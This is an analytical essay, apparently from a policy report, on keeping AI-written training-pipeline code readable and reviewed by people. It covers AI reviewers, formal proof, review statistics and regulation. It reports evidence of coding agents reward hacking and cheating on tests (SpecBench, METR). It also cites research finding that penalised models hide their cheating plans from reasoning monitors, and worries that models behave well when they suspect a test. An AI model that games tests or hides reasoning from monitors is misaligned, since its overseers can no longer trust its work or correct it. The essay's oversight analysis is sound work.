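A legibility requirement is based on the premise that people should read most of the pipeline, but many people who build software with AI have stopped reading most of their code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam meant this as a warning, but others recommend reading less. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) tells developers to "read less, steer more", but adds that anyone who wants to understand the code line by line should treat the AI as a very fast typist rather than an independent teammate. If tests and AI reviewers catch what human readers would catch, the requirement wastes weeks on every run.

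### Code arranged for agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, because other agents do almost all of the reviewing. At 300 lines an hour, reading the code once would have taken about 3,300 hours, more than the three engineers who started the project could have worked in five months.

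Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't match human taste, provided it is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". The team gave up human reading of the code, but many of its rules would fit in a legibility requirement. Code must follow a fixed sequence of layers, and automatic checks enforce naming conventions and limits on file size. Plans and design documents are kept with the code, and an agent regularly looks for outdated ones. The team prefers "boring" technologies because agents handle them more easily. Modular, documented, conventional code evidently helps agents as well as humans.

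It could take that risk because mistakes in its product are easy to undo. Lopopolo argues for merging quickly because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". An engineer can fix a bug in an internal app the same day, but a company that discovers a bad data filter after a three-month training run may have to repeat the run. Lopopolo also doesn't know how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over years.

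AI systems write tidy functions partly because they learned from code that people wrote. Those trained to produce better pipelines could plausibly drop such habits, as Go programs did when they began by imitating people and then, after training against themselves, played moves that experts struggled to explain. But the rules of Go determine who won, so a program can win with moves nobody understands. No comparable rule determines whether a data recipe has produced the model people wanted. If AI-written code does become alien to people, requiring it to be readable will sacrifice more capability, but the reasons for the requirement will remain.

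### The compiler analogy

A compiler translates a programmer's code into the instructions that a chip runs, and programmers trust the result without reading it. Mechanical Orchard, a company that uses AI to modernize mainframe software, discusses using language models in the same way. People would write a specification in English, the AI would turn it into code, and people would have no more need to read that code than they have to read machine instructions now. Thoughtworks' *AI-generated code* (2026), a podcast from a software consultancy, discusses the same idea, and the firm's staff disagree about it.

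Programmers can ignore compiler output because they have already read the source code, which describes exactly what the program should do. The language's definition fixes what each line means, and a compiler that departs from that meaning has a bug. Many people use the same compiler, so somebody usually finds such bugs.

An English specification settles much less. Suppose it tells the predecessor to write five solutions to each practice problem and keep the problems whose solutions largely agree. The predecessor could follow this instruction by requiring at least three matching solutions, or at least four. If each solution has a 60% chance of being right and wrong answers never match, the first rule keeps 68% of the problems and the second keeps 34%. To find out which rule will run, somebody has to read the code, or a specification detailed enough to amount to code.

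An AI can also change the meaning of an exact source when translating it. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of a C function that adds one to a number, translated into Python. In C, adding one to the largest number a signed variable can hold has no defined result, so the program might crash or do anything else. Python produces a larger number. None of the leading models detected the difference. Newer ones may, but there is still no guarantee that a language model's translation will behave like the original.

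### What AI reviewers catch

The evidence for AI reviewers is stronger. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that, if it had reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached users. The company considers the engineers who wrote that code among the best in the world at building such systems.

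This is a good reason to add an AI reviewer but a much weaker reason to remove the human ones, because the sample contains only bugs that people had let through. Suppose people find 67 of 100 errors, as in the Java experiment on unfamiliar code, and an AI reviewer finds a third of the other 33. Together they find 78. To match the people on its own, the AI reviewer would also have to find 56 of the 67 errors that they find, and a study of incidents can't measure how many of those it would catch.

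The bugs in Anthropic's sample had also caused trouble that somebody noticed. A filter that quietly removes most of the geometry problems from the training data causes no incident, so a retrospective like this would never include it.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they are all copies of one model, because they may miss the same errors. Suppose each copy misses 20% of errors. If the misses were independent, all five reviewers in a group of five would miss only one error in 3,125. But if half of each copy's misses were errors that every copy overlooks, all five would miss about one error in ten. The model's predecessor may overlook the same errors, so at least one reviewer should come from a different developer.

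Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. It seems right to put that burden of proof on the company when a training run is expensive to repeat, but AI review doesn't have to be very accurate to do better than people who miss a third of the errors in short methods.

### What results can reveal

Testing and fixing code until the problems are gone works well for errors that affect something the tests measure. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much can get past the tests by having coding agents build 30 systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of 110,000. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, and a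 hidden test could require both in a single query.

The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, where Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower. The largest gap was 21 points on systems of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gaps. More rounds of testing and fixing did not reliably close the gaps. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the latest ones may do better still, but companies also give them larger jobs.

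Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", though many of the failures look like ordinary bugs, in which features work alone but break in combination. Agents also sometimes cheat on tests deliberately or get around the checks on their work. In its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR judged at least 16% of successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated such runs. With a range that wide, the results alone are weak evidence of what the model can do.

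A company should hide some of its own tests from the predecessor. But somebody has to know which combinations matter, and much of a pipeline has no correct output to test against.

Repeated testing can even make a score less accurate, because people look harder for the cause of a disappointing result than of a welcome one. Suppose the evaluation code has ten bugs. Five raise the successor's score by two points each and five lower it by two points each, so the score happens to be right. A team that investigates only low scores will fix the five bugs that lower the score and end up with one ten points too high. Someone reading the code has no reason to notice one group of bugs more than the other.

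### Undetected errors in safety research

An inflated score does the most damage when it is part of the evidence that a successor is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing and fixing works less well for safety than for other research. A team can improve a model's capability by measuring it, changing the pipeline and measuring again, but it can't test safety by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm. It has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how well the results predict the model's behavior in real use. If that judgment is wrong but convincing, the company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

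Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect errors in AI-written safety research to be harder to spot than human ones, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Some will be mistakes a person would hardly make. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Ten reassuring studies may also share one bad assumption and so provide little more evidence than one study.

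They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. One of their examples of a crisp task is writing code for an experiment. "Crisp" fits code for a programming contest, where an automatic checker decides whether the answer is right, but I doubt it fits a training pipeline.

The instruction about practice problems had two correct implementations with very different effects, and only someone who knew what the researchers wanted could choose between them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that seemingly crisp tasks contain "many judgement calls about details". Checking whether code does what its designers intended therefore takes some judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues' warning about undetected errors applies to the code as well as to the conclusions. Chen and colleagues are also cautious, limiting their results on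 their agents' 1,601 training methods to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

The same argument counts against relying on human reading alone. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and a reviewer can understand every line of a grader and still misjudge what it will reward.

### How a machine could certify 17 million lines

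Mathematicians recently accepted a proof that nobody could have read in full. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct on four grounds:

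1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Only the first of these depends on people understanding mathematics, and the statement they had to understand is short: every zero of a certain function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) wrote a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

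Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files separately and confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also began a readable account, but on November 22 the 265-page draft still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Rubinstein could therefore be sure that the theorem was true before being able to write out why. A 76,000-line version of the proof followed on November 25 and also passed Rubinstein's checks. One person could read it in about six weeks. It is much easier to study than the long version, which was already certain.

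A computer can check a proof of any length, but people first have to agree on what it should prove. Some famous problems still lack a usable formal statement. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* lists its statements of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete, and so not valid targets for a proof.

### Exact statements in a training pipeline

Some parts of a pipeline can have a statement of this kind. A program that removes exact duplicates from the training data, for instance, should meet three conditions:

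1. No document appears twice in the output.
2. Every document in the output was in the input.
3. Every document in the input appears in the output.

A program that deletes everything meets the first two requirements in the specification. If the specification left out the third, a computer could prove that program correct. A person has to notice the omission, which is far easier in a three-line specification than in several hundred lines of optimized code.

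Other parts are just as easy to specify. Restarting from a saved copy should give the same result as never having stopped. Splitting a batch across a thousand chips should give the same update as processing it on one chip, apart from rounding. The successor should be trained on each document the number of times set in the recipe.

Removing near-duplicates, by contrast, requires somebody to decide how similar two documents can be before one is removed, and to give a reason. Quality filters, mixture weights and rewards for helpfulness all depend on decisions like this. A proof could show that a filter drops every document with a score below 0.4, but not that 0.4 is a sensible threshold.

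### Which checks could replace reading

A company could therefore divide its pipeline roughly as follows:

| Part of the pipeline | Check that could replace reading | What people still read |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels, and code that splits work across chips | Equivalence tests or a proof | The reference version and the tolerance |
| Exact deduplication, data loading, saving and restarting | A proof, or tests on many generated inputs | The conditions the code must meet |
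| Job scheduling and dashboards | AI review and tests for crashes | Access permissions and a random sample of files |
| Data filters and mixture weights | None | All of the code, and samples of what it removes |
| Reward, grading and evaluation code | None | All of the code |

AI reviewers are still useful for the parts in the last two rows, for example to compare the written account with the code, but people should read those parts as well.

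Before AI review replaces human reading for scheduling code and dashboards, the company should test the AI reviewer on planted errors. If the reviewer finds all 59 of 59, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors like those, because a reviewer with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The company should retest each new version of the reviewer on new errors.

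The time saved depends on how much of the pipeline falls in the first three rows. Suppose those rows cover 60,000 of 100,000 lines, and people read 6,000 lines of reference versions, conditions and samples in place of those 60,000. At the reading pace assumed earlier, six reviewers would finish in about nine days instead of nearly three weeks.

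## Whether productivity pressure wears the requirement down

Even a nine-day review delays a run, and a company can avoid the delay by waiving the rule for that run. The first waiver may be reasonable, because the change is small, the tests pass and a rival is about to release a model. After enough such waivers, nobody reads the pipeline, even though the legibility requirement still officially applies.

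### How waivers accumulate

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move daily practice toward the limit of safe operation. A well-designed system has several layers of protection, so ignoring one usually has no visible effect, and people conclude that they can safely ignore it again.

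Skipping a pipeline review fits this account well. It saves days immediately, while a bad data filter may not do harm until months later, or may do harm that nobody traces back to it. So most of what the staff see will suggest that waiving the review was fine.

Each waiver also makes the next review longer. Suppose a pipeline has 100,000 lines and every run changes a random tenth of them. If reviewers read the last version, they have 10,000 lines to read, which takes 33 hours at 300 lines an hour. If the company has skipped *k* reviews in a row, the share of lines that nobody has read in their current form is

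unread share = 1 − 0.9^(*k* + 1)

The share rises from 19% after one skipped review to 47% after five, when reading those lines takes 156 hours. A company that found 33 hours too long is unlikely to accept 156.

The reviewers may also be getting slower. Bodkin and colleagues cite Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee because the people in charge lose practice. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of them and felt less ownership. Writing essays is very different from reviewing training code, but if lost practice slowed reviewers from 300 lines an hour to 200, the 156 hours calculated above would become 234.

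Competition adds to this pressure. In the earlier calculation, a company that followed the requirement needed about 11% more compute to match a rival that didn't. Bodkin and colleagues raise the same objection to their own comprehension audits, which labs might gradually weaken to stay ahead. They reply that a company's leaders have their own reasons to fear losing understanding, and that outside rules binding every competitor would be the strongest protection. The first point is not very reassuring, because the harm from lost understanding may take years to appear, while a missed release date hurts the company within the quarter.

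Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much AI development as possible to AI, which necessarily means less human oversight. If so, a legibility requirement conflicts with the companies' plans from the start, not only after gradual drift, and limiting waivers will not be enough to protect it.

### What people at the companies say

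The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic makes careful review hard to fit into a day. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need a full working day to review eight times as much with the same care.

An example from Anthropic shows how tempting it can be to skim. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Reading each fix for 15 minutes would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. That is far less than four years, but it would feel like a long wait for fixes that already seem to work.

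Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and treats this as evidence that the code works. It probably is, at least in part. But people who have stopped looking closely would also intervene less often, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for customers on developing software with AI, says that faster coding moves the bottleneck to planning, review and deployment, and that the old controls "stop matching reality". The guide still recommends keeping humans in the loop, but a manager under pressure could easily take it as a reason to drop a slow review.

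Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, set out a scale for this transition in *Steps of AI Adoption*, posted on July 16, 2026. He wrote that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarize the scale, step 3 relies on automatic reviews and on controls over agents' inputs, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Neither step requires documentation that humans can understand or any check that they understand the work.

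Some OpenAI researchers describe the change more bluntly. Daniel Selsam, quoted earlier as barely looking at raw code, made that remark in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026). The statement is mainly about the danger that models will behave well whenever they suspect a test, but Selsam also writes that people at the labs are losing both "the ability and the will" to take real responsibility for research that models carry out. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote on X that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another had produced. By roon's estimate, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

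*AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) retells a similar account from an outsider, Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who looked through a GPU kernel with OpenAI engineers. Nanos said they knew the hardware and the concepts well but had no idea what the kernel's code did. He wasn't alarmed, because the AI tested the kernel and it performed well. Unreadable code also matters least in the kernel part of a pipeline, provided people understand a reference version and the tests that compare the kernel with it.

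These remarks come from only a few people, none of whom says whether anyone reads the reward code or the data recipes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's official account, is calmer and says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. That is compatible with what Selsam and roon describe, since a person can decide to scale up a run after looking only at a chart of results.

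The volume of work that AI agents produce makes it hard for researchers to check it closely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. A researcher who wanted to check all of it in as much detail as their own work would have no time left for research.

### Review in open-source AI projects

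Companies don't publish how carefully their staff review code, but open-source projects leave a public record. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 through June 2026. The repositories merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter.

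By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had a trace of AI use, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" line or an agent's account name. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines per quarter in early 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026.

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 high-volume accounts in a separate group. Each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters, which usually takes automation. I calculated the two middle columns of this table from their monthly totals.

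| Pull requests | With a human review | Lines in each reviewed one | Comments on each reviewed one | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 366 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| No AI detected, June 2026 | 79% | 603 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| AI detected, June 2026 | 71% | 772 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 228 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 732 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

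Among pull requests from ordinary accounts, the share that got a human review hardly changed for those with no trace of AI. It was lower for those with a trace, by a median of 8 points over the nine months. That gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by number of contributors instead of pull requests, so a few busy projects may account for it.

Review comments fell much further. In June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on code with no detected AI, and 36% as many on code with detected AI. For projects active throughout, the figures were 52% and 36%, so new projects joining the sample don't explain the drop.

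The decline looks less dramatic in the middle columns than in those percentages. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, with or without detected AI. The rest of the decline comes from the size of the pull requests, which grew by 65% without detected AI and doubled with it. So reviewers seem to be putting slightly less effort into each request, while the requests contain far more code. This is still bad for a legibility requirement, because the reviewer has to understand all of the code.

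The drop in reviews for high-volume accounts, from 49% to 20%, comes mostly from projects that were new or previously quiet. Among projects active throughout, the June 2026 figure was 44%. But these accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Partly because of this, the share of all merged pull requests with a human review fell from 76% to 69%. About 12,000 were merged without one in the first quarter of 2024, and about 45,500 in the second quarter of 2026.

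These numbers don't measure whether reviewers understood the code. A review counts even if the reviewer clicked "approve" without reading, and a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong leaves no comments. There would also be fewer comments if the code were cleaner or if an AI reviewer caught the small problems first. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally comment on. Many pull requests in the "no AI detected" group probably contain AI-written code too, which may be why the two groups look so similar.

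Open-source projects may also be a poor guide to a frontier company, which can order its staff both to review code and to work faster. Bodkin and colleagues present the figures only as a reason for auditors to look more closely. There is some reason for concern in a 2014 study they cite, which linked lower participation in review to more defects after release in three large software projects.

### Evidence that faster work need not mean worse work

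Some findings point the other way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reverted did not rise.

This is good evidence that output can increase a lot without quality collapsing. It is weaker evidence about training pipelines, because a developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a bad data filter can easily go unnoticed. If the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays constant, the number of reverted changes also doubles, and presumably more bad changes go unnoticed.

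A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), which MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, suggests that companies may gain less from skipping review than they expect. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Something between writing code and releasing it limits the benefit. If it is human review, people are still reviewing code, and there will be strong pressure to cut that work. If much of the extra code isn't worth releasing, a company could merge less of it and reduce reviewers' work. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. At the upper end of these figures, though, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding as it did without AI, so anyone who wants to understand a whole release has more to read.

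Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This contradicts the claim that people have already left the process at every leading company. But a person can steer a change by telling the agent that the result looks wrong, without opening the code. So 88% is an upper limit on the share of changes that people understood through working on them, and the true share could be much lower.

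The situation may also be changing quickly. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents at Google DeepMind now control part of the computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab hasn't said how large that part is.

### Readable reasoning as a precedent

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. AI companies have already tried to keep this reasoning readable under competitive pressure. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and cheat anyway. They suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some performance to keep the reasoning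 informative.

*The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (Lovely, 2026) describes this kind of restraint as one of the few areas where companies' voluntary self-governance had mostly worked. Then, according to a report by The Information that Lovely summarizes, OpenAI trained its Astra model with a technique that made it more capable but harder to understand. Lovely fears that other companies can now follow.

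This account is secondhand and gives no figures for how much capability OpenAI gained or how much readability it lost. The norm has also not vanished everywhere, since Faisal reports that Google DeepMind keeps its agents' reasoning visible to people.

Still, the norm of keeping models' reasoning readable resembles a legibility requirement in uncomfortable ways. Models at first reasoned in readable language because they had learned from human writing, which is also why they write fairly tidy code. Keeping the reasoning readable therefore required little sacrifice until someone found a better-performing alternative. The norm had no agreed threshold, and no outsider could stop a company from abandoning it. A rule about pipelines would be even easier to abandon quietly, because the public can use a finished model but never sees the code that trained it.

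### A public limit on unread code

Rasmussen's remedy for drift was to make the limit of safe operation visible, so people could tell when they were close to it. A company could publish the share of its pipeline code that no current employee has read, and set a maximum. With the numbers above, a 20% maximum would allow one skipped review, which leaves 19% unread, but not a second, which leaves 27%.

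Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does anything like this yet. Bodkin and colleagues note that both publish measures of how much research AI performs and how often people intervene. Neither company measures whether its staff understand the work, and neither has named a level at which its figures would trigger a limit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest other signals that a company could take from its records of people working with agents, such as how long people spend inspecting the output and how much they revise the documentation.

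They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), some of whom doubted that anyone could define useful red lines for automated research. One complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. This is a fair objection to a limit on lines of code or hours of AI work, but it has less force against a limit on unread code, because the rule is meant to prevent code from going unread.

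A limit like this is easy to game, since an engineer can scroll through a file and mark it as read. The company should count a file only if the reader could pass a test on it, and should check this on a random sample of files. It also has to decide what happens when a reader leaves. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time for the remaining staff to regain an understanding of an important system, and say that staff who still don't understand it by then should stop extending it until they do.

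I suggest that each waiver name the files it covers and expire after a single run, and that the company not grant another until somebody has read the code from the last one. No waiver should cover reward, grading or evaluation code. These conditions keep unread code from accumulating across runs. In the example, reviewers would never face more than 19,000 lines, which would take 63 hours to read instead of 156 hours.

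The company should also record which later problems occurred in code that had a waiver. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues (2026) to compare the defects a company finds with how much human and automated review the faulty code received. The results would arrive late and leave out defects nobody found, but they could show whether waivers were as harmless as they seemed at the time.

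### Who can refuse a waiver

A limit does little good if the people who want to start the run can also raise the limit. Under the audit proposal, engineering and research leaders enforce the limits, and auditors check whether they comply. A legibility requirement would be safer if the final decision belonged to someone whose bonus and reputation don't depend on the release date. The launch program described earlier makes this practical because it won't run code without a valid approval. Someone outside the research team could hold the only account that can issue an approval or a waiver.

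OpenAI's nonprofit board already has a Safety and Security Committee that could take on such a role. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board in September 2026, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He also asks the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

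Board members would not have time to read a training pipeline, but they could approve or refuse each waiver and publish how many they had granted. Their main weakness would be that they depend on the research team to tell them what the waived code does and how urgent the run is.

Outside auditors could give them a second source. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither promise includes testing what the staff understand, and existing standards don't fill the gap:

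- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, checks that a company has management processes. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates for it.
- AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, covers their access to models, data and documents, but not to the source code or the people who wrote it.
- A 2026 auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues includes months of deep access and interviews with staff, but the interviews are about how processes work in practice.

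The prospect of an audit may help even before one takes place. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But an auditor is a weak safeguard if the company can send them away, and competition will be strongest when the audit is most inconvenient.

### What the law requires

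The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a documented pipeline. Under Article 53, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation of it, including the training process, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents. They include:

- the training methods and the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made";
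- what the model is designed to optimize;
- the type and origin of the training data, how the company obtained and selected it, and how it cleaned and filtered it;
- the computing power and time that training took.

The company must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Much of this overlaps with the written accounts described earlier, especially the duty to give reasons. But the Act doesn't require the documentation to exist before the run starts, set a standard for how readable the code must be, or require the company to show that anyone on its staff could explain the choices. So a predecessor could write the whole file, and the company could submit it without any engineer having understood it.

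The Act does mention human understanding in Article 14. High-risk AI systems, such as some that screen job applicants, must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article is vague about how much understanding is enough. The article also concerns people who supervise a system in use, not the engineers who approve its training code.

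State laws in the US require developers to disclose less about training. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources, the kinds of data, any cleaning or other processing and its purpose, and whether the developer used synthetic data. A company can comply with a few general paragraphs. The law doesn't cover the training code, the reward code or the order of the data.

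California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, address catastrophic risk. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes their shared framework as public safety plans, reports on models, reports on risks from a company's internal use of AI, and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, follows the same outline. The reports on internal use are the natural place for a company to disclose how much of its next pipeline AI wrote and how much of that people read, but the laws don't require either figure.

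Illinois also passed an AI safety law in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite it along with New York's law and the EU's code of practice, but they know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes a company prove its staff understand what they are building before it may continue.

Legislators have written such duties for other industries. In the US, nuclear reactor operators must pass a licensing examination, and executives must personally certify their company's financial statements. In the EU, a qualified person must certify each batch of a medicine. Bodkin and colleagues caution that these rules concern systems whose principles people understand well, while nobody fully understands a trained model. That is a good reason not to examine engineers on why a model behaves as it does, but a data filter or a grader is ordinary software, and an examiner can reasonably expect an engineer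 to explain it.

A law could also remove most of the reward for skipping review, which no company can do alone. The AI Futures Project has proposed a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A similar delay between submitting a pipeline and running it would suit a legibility requirement better. If every company had to wait three weeks, a rival that didn't read its pipeline would start no sooner than one that did. Companies could still skip review to save on reviewers' salaries, so an inspector would have to check that someone had read the pipeline during the wait. A national law would not slow developers abroad, and companies would probably cite this to argue for an exemption.
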